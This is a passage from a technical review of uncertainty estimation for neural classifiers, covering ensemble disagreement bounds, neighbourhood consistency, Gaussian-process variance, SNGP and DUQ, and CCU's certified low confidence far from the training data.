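4. The variance of M predictions equals the sum of their squared differences over all pairs, divided by M². There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the first term contributes at most 2L²ε². The last term contributes exactly σ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the d's divided by M² is at most σ/√2, so the middle term contributes at most 2√2 × Lεσ.
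5. These three contributions add up to (√2 × L × ε + σ)².

### The uncertainty difference bound

Taking square roots shows that the standard deviation at the test input exceeds σ by at most √2 × L × ε. The same argument holds with the test input and the reference point swapped, so the two standard deviations differ by at most √2 × L × ε, which is an uncertainty difference bound.

The factor √2 is unnecessary. The proof above allows every pair of models to move in opposite directions, but if three models each predict a single number, at least two of them must move the same way or stay put. A shorter argument treats all the models at once. The list of predictions at the test input is the list at the reference point plus a list of changes. Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality, meaning that the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. No change is larger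 than L × ε, so the standard deviation of the changes can't be larger either. This gives:

difference between the two standard deviations ≤ L × ε

For example, let σ be 0.05, L be 1 and ε be 0.1. Theorem 2 limits the standard deviation at the test input to 0.141 + 0.05, or about 0.19, while the sharper bound limits it to 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. No smaller limit holds in general, because two models can reach 0.15. Suppose they predict 0.45 and 0.55 at the reference point and 0.35 and 0.65 at the test input. Each prediction moves by 0.1, and the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

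The distance is hard to interpret without L. If an engineer halves every embedding, all distances halve, but the heads must become twice as steep to give the same predictions. Park and colleagues note that L is 1 for heads with suitably normalised layers. The best head for a task may be much steeper. If L is 10, the limit in the example becomes 1.05, which is useless because the standard deviation of a set of probabilities can never exceed 0.5.

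The bound holds for every shared neighbour. As with the error bounds in robot control, the nearest neighbour doesn't always give the lowest limit.

### Inputs without a shared neighbour

Theorem 3 is a partial converse. It assumes that the reference set is reliable, so that any two models' predictions differ by at most some small amount s at every reference point. It also assumes that the heads are bi-Lipschitz, with L as the upper factor and m as the lower one. If no reference point is close to the test input in all the models, then at least one of the following holds:

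- The input is OOD, which here means that it is far from the whole reference set in every model.
- The input is unreliable, which means that at least two models' predictions for it differ by more than s.

To prove this, suppose that neither holds. Then some reference point lies within ε of the test input in at least one model, and that model's predictions at the two points differ by at most Lε. Every other model agrees with it to within s at both points, so its own two predictions differ by at most Lε + 2s. Since no head shrinks a distance to less than m times its original value, the two points are at most (Lε + 2s)/m apart in every model. The reference point is therefore a shared neighbour, which contradicts the assumption.

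The theorem uses two different radii to define "close". With L = 1, m = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the first radius is 0.1 and the second is 0.4. If an input's best shared neighbour is 0.3 away, between the two radii, the theorem doesn't determine whether the input is reliable.

The requirement on the heads is the larger problem. Park and colleagues write that linear heads satisfy it, but that is true only if the head doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 coordinates, while a head that separates two classes outputs one or two numbers. Such a head ignores at least 510 directions, so two embeddings that are far apart along one of them get the same prediction. Then m is zero and the second radius is infinite. This is feature collapse again, this time in the head, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover the heads in Park and colleagues' experiments.

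### Noisy copies of a single model

Training ten embedding models takes a lot of compute, and many users have only one model. Park and colleagues create variants of a single model by adding random Gaussian noise to its weights. In a few variants, the reference point may be far from the test input, so requiring the two points to be close in every variant would be too strict.

Theorem 4 gives the same variance bound with averages in place of maxima. Here ε is the fourth root of the average fourth power of the distance, and L averages the heads' Lipschitz constants in the same way. A prediction changes by at most a Lipschitz constant times a distance. The variance bound squares this product, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality squares each factor again to separate them, which gives the fourth powers. If the reference point is 0.1 away in nine variants and 0.5 away in the tenth, ε is 0.5 in Theorem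 2 and about 0.28 in Theorem 4. The shorter argument removes the √2 here as well.

This variance only measures how sensitive the predictions are to noise in the weights. With no noise, it is zero for every input and every model, so the user must choose a noise level at which the variants differ on some inputs and agree on others.

### Counting shared neighbours

Calculating either bound requires the heads, because both L and σ depend on the task. Park and colleagues want to avoid using the heads, so in practice they count shared neighbours. They draw 5,000 reference images from the pre-training data and find the 100 nearest to the test input in each model. For each pair of models, they divide the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists share 60 images, the result is 60/140, or about 0.43. Two random lists would share about two images, for a result of about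 0.01. The neighbourhood consistency score is the sum of these results over all pairs of models, divided by M².

The reasoning is that an input with many shared neighbours is more likely to have one that is both close and reliable. The score measures neither property. Every input has 100 nearest neighbours, however distant they are. If a photograph of a truck had the same 100 handwritten digits as its nearest neighbours under every model, the photograph would get the highest possible score, even though the nearest digit might be too far away for the bound to be useful. Park and colleagues also define a version that counts only neighbours within a fixed radius, which is closer to Theorem 2, but they replaced it because a suitable radius is hard to choose.

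The score also compares models in pairs, while Theorem 2 requires one neighbour that all the models share. Suppose the first of three models lists images A and B as neighbours, the second lists B and C, and the third lists A and C. Every pair of lists has an image in common, but no image is on all three. Neighbourhood consistency is therefore not a certificate, and only experiments can show how well it works.

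For a single model, the method does the same count over noisy copies of that model. Park and colleagues tried 21 noise levels between 0.00001 and 1 and kept the one at which the scores of the pre-training images varied most. Choosing the level this way needs no labels, and in most of their tests the results were close to those of the best noise level.

### When nearer inputs are less reliable

Park and colleagues tested the score on embedding models trained without labels by three methods, SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. For each combination of method, network and data set, they trained ten models from different random seeds. They fitted linear heads to distinguish pairs of classes and measured performance on each test image by entropy and Brier score. Entropy measures how confident the averaged prediction is, whether or not it is right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted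 probabilities and the correct answer.

They compared each score with these measures using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.3 means the rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, and a negative τ means they disagree more often than they agree. The table shows the results for the larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100. The signs are arranged so that a positive number means the score worked as intended.

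| Training method | Performance measure | Shared neighbours | Nearest-neighbour distance | Variance of raw embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Entropy | 0.31 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| SimCLR | Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| BYOL | Entropy | 0.32 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| BYOL | Brier score | 0.17 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| MoCo | Entropy | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| MoCo | Brier score | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.11 |

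The variance of the raw embeddings was useless or worse, as expected from Theorem 1. More surprisingly, with BYOL, the image closer to the reference data received the less confident prediction in about two out of three pairs. A shift in the data can't explain this, because the test and training images came from the same data set.

It doesn't contradict Theorem 2 either. If L = 1, an input at distance 0.1 from a neighbour with a standard deviation of 0.3 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.4, while an input at distance 0.2 from a neighbour on which all the models agree can have a standard deviation of at most 0.2. The nearer input has the weaker guarantee because the models disagree more on its neighbour, which can't be determined from distance alone.

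For SimCLR and MoCo, distance had a positive correlation in every test of this kind. For MoCo with ResNet-50 on the simpler CIFAR-10, it slightly outperformed shared neighbours on entropy, at 0.38 against 0.376. For BYOL, the correlation was negative in three of the four combinations of network and data set. It was also negative in all twelve BYOL results when the researchers trained the embedding models on one data set and the heads on another, ranging from −0.09 to −0.31.

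The results depended heavily on the choice of metric. The figures above are for embeddings scaled to length 1. Without this scaling, distance correlated negatively with confidence in all twelve combinations of training method, network and data set. For MoCo with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, τ fell from 0.35 to −0.07. Park and colleagues suspect that reliable images tend to have longer embeddings, which puts them in the outer regions of the space, where points are farther apart. This can't fully explain the results for BYOL, which were negative even with scaling.

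They also note that a picture of a fox may lie next to a dog in one model and next to a cat in another. Its nearest-neighbour distance is small in both, so distance doesn't reveal that the models disagree about which image is the neighbour. This explains why distance might carry little information, but not why it would point the wrong way. Li and colleagues identify a related difficulty in OOD detection, where only a few of an embedding's dimensions help to separate unfamiliar inputs, and these usually can't be identified unless the model has seen such inputs.

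In some fields, distance to the nearest neighbour tracks prediction quality very well. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) tests models that predict how a cell's gene activity responds to an intervention. Across 12 configurations, the distance from the predicted response to the nearest response in the training data had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with a measure of prediction quality. When the researchers instead measured distance between the model's embeddings of the interventions, the correlation was weaker in all 12, by 0.48 on average. The usefulness of the nearest neighbour therefore depended on the space in which they measured distance.

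Shared neighbours are a more consistent indicator than distance, but still a weak one. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three image models trained in quite different ways, using the 50 nearest neighbours in each. Across nine data sets, disagreement about the neighbours had an average τ of 0.18 with the Brier score, so it ranked about 59% of image pairs correctly. A small network that predicted this disagreement from only one model's embedding did slightly better, at 0.21. For single models with added noise, Park and colleagues report correlations between 0.12 and 0.36 in all their two-class tests on familiar data.

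### Models that agree and are wrong

Theorem 2 measures performance by agreement among the models, without reference to the correct answer, so ten heads that all mistake a dog for a cat can have a variance of zero. When all the models are wrong in the same way about a neighbour, the uncertainty difference bound guarantees that they will nearly agree on a close test input, where they may well be wrong again.

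In the experiments with BYOL, shared neighbours were a good guide to whether a prediction would be confident but almost no guide to whether it would be right. When ResNet-50 heads sorted the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups in one step, the τ between shared neighbours and confidence was 0.44, but with the Brier score it was only 0.07. For single models with added noise, the two figures were 0.55 and 0.02. Park and colleagues describe their correlations as consistently positive, but two of their Brier results for BYOL models with heads trained on the STL-10 data set were slightly negative, at −0.003 and −0.023.

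Training from different random seeds doesn't guarantee that models will make different mistakes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for graph data, such as readings from linked traffic sensors. The networks' weights differed after training, but they computed nearly the same function. They still agreed when the data shifted and their errors grew. A Gaussian process that reported much more uncertainty scored better on the traffic data. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, describes a systematically biased ensemble that reported too little epistemic uncertainty on synthetic data. Part of the ensemble's bias showed up as noise in the data.

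*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) explains this mathematically. If the training objective has only one solution, all the models in the ensemble reach it, and their disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. If it has many, the disagreement depends on how large the random starting weights were, which the engineer chose. The disagreement can therefore overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty without any change in the data.

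Models from different developers share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of four-option questions, the models matched more often than the one time in three expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Matches were more common between models from the same company and between models that were both highly accurate. Agreement within an ensemble of the best available models may therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is right.

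## Gaussian-process uncertainty and distance to the data

The members of an ensemble can agree on an input far from all their training data, because training doesn't force their predictions to differ there. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. It returns a predicted value and a variance for every input, and two inequalities relate this variance to the distance to the nearest training point. The first guarantees that the variance is low when a training point is close. The second guarantees that some training point is nearby when the variance is low, though its bound on the distance is loose.

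### How the variance falls as data arrive

Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature along a metal rod and has not yet measured it anywhere. A Gaussian process starts with a bell curve of possible temperatures at each position, and it assumes that nearby positions have similar temperatures. A function called the kernel sets how similar, by giving the covariance between the values at any two positions. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

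k(d) = exp(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance between the two positions, in units of a length scale that the engineer chooses or fits to data. The variance before any measurement is k(0), which is 1. The correlation between two values is 0.88 at half a length scale, 0.14 at two length scales and practically zero at five.

Now the engineer measures the temperature at a position z with a thermometer whose errors have variance s². The variance at any other position x changes as follows:

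new variance at x = old variance at x − (old covariance between x and z)² / (old variance at z + s²)

The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so a measurement can never raise the variance. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the engineer measured but not on the measured temperatures, which do not appear in the formula.

### An upper limit from the nearest training point

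The order of the measurements makes no difference to the final variance, so one can start with the training point nearest to the test input. If its distance is d, it lowers the variance from k(0) to k(0) − k(d)²/(k(0) + s²). The other points can only lower it further. Therefore:

variance at the test input ≤ k(0) − k(d)² / (k(0) + s²)

*Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) improves on this limit. With a noise variance of 0.01, the limit is about 0.02 at a distance of 0.1 length scales, 0.23 at 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Since the variance is 1 without any data, a single training point two length scales away guarantees a reduction of only about 0.02.

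When the measurements are noisy, the number of neighbours also matters. Lederer and colleagues prove that if m training points lie within distance d, one can replace s² with s²/m. With a noise variance of 1, one training point at half a length scale gives a limit of 0.61, and ten give 0.29. Adding more points at that distance lowers the limit further, but never below 0.22.

The true variance can be much lower, because a Gaussian process also combines information from points on different sides of the test input. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) reviews results for noise-free data that use the fill distance, a local version of the covering radius. The smoother the kernel, the faster the variance falls as the gaps between training points shrink. *Posterior Covariance Structures in Gaussian Processes* (2024) tests approximating the variance from only the nearest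 training points. The result had the wrong shape and size, even with up to 60% of the points as neighbours.

*Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) uses a bound on how much a Gaussian process's standard deviation can differ between two inputs. For a kernel that depends only on distance, the difference is at most √(2k(0) − 2k(d)), where d is the distance between the inputs. This bound is the standard deviation, before any measurement, of the difference between the function's values at the two inputs. Measurements can't increase it, so by the triangle inequality for standard deviations the bound also holds after measurements. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound is never more than d.

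At a training point with a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation is at most 0.10. Half a length scale away, the difference bound therefore gives an upper limit of 0.58, while the nearest-point limit is 0.48. The difference bound is looser here, but it can be applied from any input whose variance is known, even if that input is not a training point.

### What a low variance proves about distance

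The converse requires the formula for all n training points at once. Let **k** be the list of covariances between the test input and each training point, and let K be the table of covariances among the training points. The variance is then:

k(0) − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**

A lower limit follows in three steps.

1. K is a covariance matrix, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Adding the noise variance raises every eigenvalue to at least s².
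2. The inverse matrix therefore has no eigenvalue above 1/s², and the subtracted term is at most the sum of the squared covariances in **k**, divided by s².
3. If the nearest training point is at distance d and the kernel falls with distance, none of the n covariances exceeds k(d), so the sum of their squares is at most n × k(d)².

This gives:

variance at the test input ≥ k(0) − n × k(d)² / s²

With 1,000 training points and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance can be below 0.5 only if 100,000 × exp(−d²) is above 0.5, which requires d to be less than about 3.5. So if the posterior variance is below 0.5, there must be a training point within 3.5 length scales of the test input.

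This conclusion is weak because function values at two points 3.5 length scales apart have a correlation of only about 0.002, and a single training point at that distance would lower the variance by about five millionths. With only one training point, a variance below 0.5 would mean that the point is within 0.83 length scales of the test input.

Part of the gap is real, because many distant points together can lower the variance as much as one close point. Suppose the 1,000 training points lie in 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions from the test input, each 2.6 length scales away. The variance at the test input is then about 0.47. So no proof could lower the distance bound for 1,000 points below 2.6 in a space with that many dimensions.

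The limit grows slowly with the amount of data, reaching about 4.4 length scales for a million points. It also grows as the noise shrinks, and the inequality gives no finite limit for noise-free data.

### The kernel decides what counts as near

Both inequalities measure distance in length scales, so their usefulness depends on choosing a suitable kernel. If the temperature on the rod varies over 1 metre but the engineer sets the length scale to 10 metres, a query 5 metres from the nearest measurement still gets a variance of at most 0.23. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the temperature varies much more smoothly along the rod than it really does. The variance formula doesn't include the measured temperatures, so it can't correct for this mistake.

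Turning the variance into a limit on the model's error requires assuming that the true function is a typical draw from the Gaussian process. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* makes this assumption and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error throughout a region stays below √(2 ln(M/δ)) times the standard deviation plus a small correction, where M is the number of grid points needed to cover the region. For 1,000 grid points and a 5% failure probability, the multiplier is about 4.5. Half a length scale from the nearest training point, the error limit could then be more than twice the standard deviation before any measurement.

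### Distance awareness

Exact Gaussian processes don't suit large sets of images. They require inverting an n × n matrix, which takes eight times as long when the data double, and distances between raw pixels have little to do with what the images show. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried to give a single neural network the same kind of uncertainty with a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process).

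They begin with a game against nature. The model has learned how labels depend on inputs within the training domain, but nature may choose any labels outside it. Giving every class the same probability minimises the worst-case loss outside the domain. With ten classes, the logarithmic loss is then 2.3 whatever the label is, while a model that gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others risks a loss of 4.6. The optimal prediction over all inputs mixes the learned prediction with equal probabilities, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain.

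Liu and colleagues conclude that a good model must be distance aware, meaning that its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the distance between the input and the training data. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it requires the probability that an input belongs to the domain, and that probability can differ between two inputs equally far from the data.

The definition also uses the average distance to the training data (squared in the 2020 paper). As in the earlier circle example, this makes the empty centre of a circle of data closer to the data than the data points themselves. Liu and colleagues give a Gaussian process as their model example. With 50 training points spread evenly around a circle with a radius of 5 length scales and a noise variance of 0.01, its variance is above 0.999 at the centre, at most about 0.1 on the circle, and close to 1 again far outside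 the circle, where the average distance is largest. The variance therefore falls and then rises as the average distance grows, so the model example fails the definition.

Liu and colleagues need an output layer whose uncertainty reflects distances between embeddings, and hidden layers that keep those distances consistent with distances between inputs.

### Keeping different inputs apart

The second requirement is the bi-Lipschitz condition, which rules out feature collapse. Ordinary training does little to enforce it, and training a network together with a Gaussian process can actively encourage collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traces this to a term in the usual training objective that penalises the logarithm of the determinant of K + s²I, where s² is the noise variance. For two training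 points and s² = 0.01, the determinant is 1.02 if their embeddings are far apart and 0.02 if they coincide. Even after the model fits the labels, training can therefore improve the objective by moving embeddings together, and the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs may end up among them.

An earlier method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), gives each class a centre in embedding space and uses the distance to the closest centre as the uncertainty. To counter collapse, DUQ adds a training penalty that pushes the gradient of the summed class scores towards length 1 at every training input. Penalising only gradients longer than 1 would enforce smoothness but still allow the network to map every input to one point.

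Even the two-sided penalty doesn't guarantee that inputs stay apart. It constrains the gradient of a single number, which points in one direction, while a 32-by-32-pixel colour image can change in 3,072 independent directions. The researchers acknowledge that collapse remains mathematically possible and that they can't fully explain why the penalty works.

They also describe a case where preventing collapse may be undesirable. Suppose the label depends only on the first of two measurements, both usually within a few units of zero, and a new input has the values 1 and 1,000. If the second measurement comes from a medical test, a doctor would want a warning. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, ignoring it is correct. The labels don't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

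SNGP relies on the structure of residual networks instead. A residual layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, the corrections at two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between them. The layer's outputs are therefore at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α times as far apart as its inputs. These factors multiply across layers. With α = 0.5 and ten layers, two inputs at distance 1 end up between 0.001 and 58 apart, while α = 0.1 narrows the range to between 0.35 and 2.6.

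SNGP uses spectral normalisation to keep α small. This is the same cap on weight matrices as in K-DAREK, and the engineer chooses its factor. The lower limit requires α to be below 1. In their own network, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the factor to 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. With that factor, 1 − α may be negative, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee any separation.

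They found another gap in SNGP, which leaves batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, unconstrained. In trained networks, some of these steps had Lipschitz constants of around 12. Constraining these steps as well restores the upper limit on the whole network, but not the lower one.

The theorem also requires the embedding to have as many dimensions as the input. The network in these experiments reduces each image from 3,072 numbers to 640, so it must discard some differences between images. In their extended 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues accept that such networks cannot strictly preserve distances, and that doing so would probably be undesirable because it would leave the network little freedom to learn.

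### The output layer and its approximation

SNGP replaces the exact Gaussian process in the output layer with an approximation that takes less computation. It multiplies the embedding by a fixed random matrix, adds random shifts and takes the cosine of each result. With 1,024 of these random features, suitably scaled, the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors approximates the squared-exponential kernel. The Gaussian process then becomes a linear model with 1,024 weights per class, and computing its uncertainty requires inverting a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, however large the training set is.

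In a classifier, the nearest training point affects the variance much less than it does on the metal rod. In SNGP's two-class formula, a training input that the model assigns to a class with probability p counts as a measurement with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 101 for p = 0.99. At that probability, one exact copy of the test input in the training set lowers the variance only from 1 to 0.99. With 1,000 copies, it falls to about 0.09. The variance therefore depends more on how many training inputs are nearby than on how close the nearest one is.

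The approximation also undermines the converse, that low variance means an input is close to the data. The exact kernel tends to zero as distance grows, but the approximate kernel with 1,024 random features fluctuates around zero with a typical size of 0.03, however far apart the inputs are. The exact kernel falls to that level at 2.6 length scales. If there is enough training data to determine all 1,024 weights, the variance is low everywhere, including far from the data.

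van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional problem. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was wide in a region without data. With a million points from the same distribution, the uncertainty there was indistinguishable from that near the data. Their own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), summarises the training set by a few learned reference points called inducing points and keeps the exact kernel. Its uncertainty outside the data was similar in both cases.

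Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 and reached a different conclusion. Their random features followed the exact Gaussian process apart from periodic ripples, while the inducing-point model failed to return to its prior prediction away from the data. They note that newer versions of the inducing-point method may fix this. Their result doesn't resolve the objection about very large training sets.

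### Early results and later tests

In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested whether their uncertainty was higher for images from other data sets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The times are for the CIFAR-10 models.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Time per image (ms) |
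|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 | 3.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 | 38.1 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 | 8.7 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 | 6.3 |

SNGP had the best score in all four tests and took about a sixth of the ensemble's time. For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, its two components helped noticeably only when combined. On text requests to a chatbot with 150 services, SNGP gave an out-of-scope request a higher uncertainty than an in-scope one with probability 0.969, compared with 0.897 for an ordinary network.

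SNGP's advantage was less clear in the results reported by van Amersfoort and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they give the same kind of ranking probability as 0.932 for an ordinary network, 0.940 for both DUQ and SNGP, 0.958 for DUE and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. They used a different measure of uncertainty for SNGP, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict, but SNGP's lead over the ensemble evidently depends on such choices.

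The same paper reports evidence of feature collapse. A network combined with a Gaussian process classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its uncertainty separated them from images of house numbers no better than chance, with a score of 0.498. With a bi-Lipschitz constraint, the score rose to 0.959. The comparison has a weakness, because the unconstrained model used a different network without residual connections.

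*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, but mostly through the residual connections. The constraints improved out-of-distribution detection on simple tasks, with no significant gain on more complex ones. Ordinary residual networks may therefore already have much of the benefit.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train to a reasonable quality with a bigger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and tuning the training carefully solved the problem.

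*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the bi-Lipschitz factors into the network, so the engineer can set both directly. Combined with DUQ, this design separated small images of clothing from images of digits and letters better than DUQ alone. It can provide a lower bound, which spectral normalisation with a factor of 3 can't, but the bound still depends on the engineer's choice of input metric.

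These methods remain in use. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) include SNGP and DUQ in *probly*, a software package for estimating uncertainty. In their ImageNet benchmark, ensembles clearly outperformed an ordinary single network at detecting images very unlike the training data. Ensembles, the computationally demanding approach that SNGP was meant to replace, are therefore still a strong alternative.

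Detecting unfamiliar data is also easier than predicting errors. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, gradually corrupted images and checked whether the uncertainty of DUQ, SNGP and similar methods tracked the model's performance. The methods were good at OOD detection, but their uncertainty predicted the model's performance on the shifted data poorly. SNGP's misses in the missing-data experiment with K-DAREK are another reason not to treat its variance as an error bound.

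## Guaranteed low confidence far from the training data

An ordinary neural classifier can become more confident far from its training data, whereas a Gaussian process returns to its prior uncertainty. In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) add density models that force the classifier's confidence down, and they prove how far an input must be from the training data for this to happen. The theorem can therefore also certify that an input is near the training data, because the model can be confident only if some training point is close.

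### Why ReLU networks grow more confident

Most image classifiers of that period used ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that there are no training data that far out to create further boundaries.

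In this last region, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The confidence, which is the probability the network gives its most likely class, depends only on these gaps. With two classes and a gap that grows by 1 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.73 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 5 and 0.99995 at distance 10. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, unless two classes have exactly the same rates of change in an outer region. Dividing all scores by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes the confidence approach 1 at a greater distance.

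The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and no image can be arbitrarily far away.

Hein and colleagues also prove a positive result for radial basis function networks. In these, each class score is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, so far from the data all scores are close to zero and all classes get nearly the same probability. For M classes and the kernel exp(−d²/2), every probability lies within ε of 1/M if the nearest-neighbour distance r satisfies:

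r² ≥ 2 × log(A / log(1 + Mε))

Here A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights over the training points. With ten classes and A = 1,000, a probability can exceed 0.9 only within 3.5 length scales of a training point. This limit is as loose as the earlier one for a Gaussian process with 1,000 points. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

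### Combining a classifier with two densities

Meinke and Hein solve it with a model called CCU (certified certain uncertainty). Next to an ordinary classifier, CCU has one density model for the training data and another for OOD data. Let q be the first density at the input, divided by the second and by λ, the assumed ratio of OOD inputs to in-distribution inputs. If the classifier gives a class probability p, CCU gives it:

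(p × q + 1/M) / (q + 1)

Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier is certain (p = 1). CCU's confidence is then 0.91 for q = 9, 0.55 for q = 1 and 0.109 for q = 0.01. The order of the classes never changes, so neither does the classifier's accuracy. The quantity q is the kind of likelihood ratio that Zhang and Wischik argued for. Meinke and Hein use 80 Million Tiny Images as the stand-in for OOD data and set λ to 1.

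Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, weighted sums of 100 bell-shaped components each. More powerful density models exist, but nobody knew how to control their values far from the data. Every OOD component must be wider than every in-distribution component, so the OOD density falls more slowly with distance and q tends to zero.

### The theorem and its proof

For a test input z, let μ be the centre of the in-distribution component nearest to z relative to its width σ. Let ν be the centre of the OOD component that contributes most at z, with width θ and weight β. Let A now be the sum of the in-distribution weights, and let Δ = θ²/σ² − 1. Theorem 3.1 states that no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/M if the nearest-neighbour distance of z is at least the sum of:

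- the distance from the nearest training point to μ
- (2/Δ + 1/√Δ) × the distance from μ to ν
- (θ/√Δ) × √(2 × log((M − 1) × A / (ε × λ × β)))

The published condition omits the factor 2 before the logarithm, and the version in the main text also omits λ. The proof below requires both.

1. Even if the classifier is certain, CCU's confidence is at most (1 + (M − 1)q)/M. It is therefore enough to show that q is at most ε/(M − 1).
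2. Let a and b be the distances from z to μ and to ν. The in-distribution density is at most A × exp(−a²/2σ²), and the OOD density is at least β × exp(−b²/2θ²).
3. By the triangle inequality, b is at most a plus the distance from μ to ν. Since θ is larger than σ, the in-distribution limit falls faster as a grows. Solving a quadratic inequality for a gives the last two terms of the condition.
4. By the triangle inequality again, a is at least the nearest-neighbour distance minus the distance from that training point to μ. This gives the first term.

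This proof uses only one fact about the neural network, that its probabilities never exceed 1, so the guarantee comes entirely from the two density models.

For an example, take ten classes and inputs with two coordinates. Let each density be a single Gaussian with the same centre, with widths 1 and 2, and let λ be 1. At the centre, the narrower density is four times the wider one, and at distance r from it:

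q = 4 × exp(−3r²/8)

The highest possible confidence is 0.82 at the centre, 0.52 at distance 2, 0.21 at distance 3 and 0.109 at distance 4. With ε = 0.1, the last term of the theorem is 3.96, and beyond that distance from the centre no class has confidence above 0.11. If the nearest training point is at distance 1 from the centre, the theorem requires a nearest-neighbour distance of 4.96. The published formula gives 2.80 instead of 3.96, but at 2.80 the confidence can still be as high as 0.26.

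### Turning the theorem round

If CCU gives any class a confidence above (1 + ε)/M, the theorem's condition must fail, so some training point is closer to the input than the sum of the three terms. In the example, a confidence above 0.11 means that the input is within 3.96 of the centre, and a confidence above 0.5 means that it is within 2.07. In the second case, if every training point is at most 1 from the centre, the input is within 3.07 of all of them. This certifies the input as in distribution in the weaker sense that it lies near the training data.

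Such a certificate is useful when the data have few dimensions and form compact clusters around the centres. In high dimensions, the radius becomes too large. If the same two Gaussians have 3,072 coordinates, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, a confidence above 0.11 means that the input is within about 75 of the centre. This bound separates typical draws from the narrow Gaussian, which are about 55 from the centre, from typical draws from the wide (OOD) Gaussian, which are about 111 from it. But the theorem adds the distance from a training point to the centre, about 55, which gives a nearest-neighbour radius of about 131. A typical draw from the wide Gaussian is only about 124 from any given training point, so it would lie within the certified radius. Raising the required confidence from 0.11 to 0.9 shortens the radius by only about 0.1.

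Anyone who has the training set can get a more precise answer by measuring the nearest-neighbour distance directly. The confidence-based certificate is mainly useful when the data are private or too large to search, since CCU needs only its 200 centres with their widths and weights.

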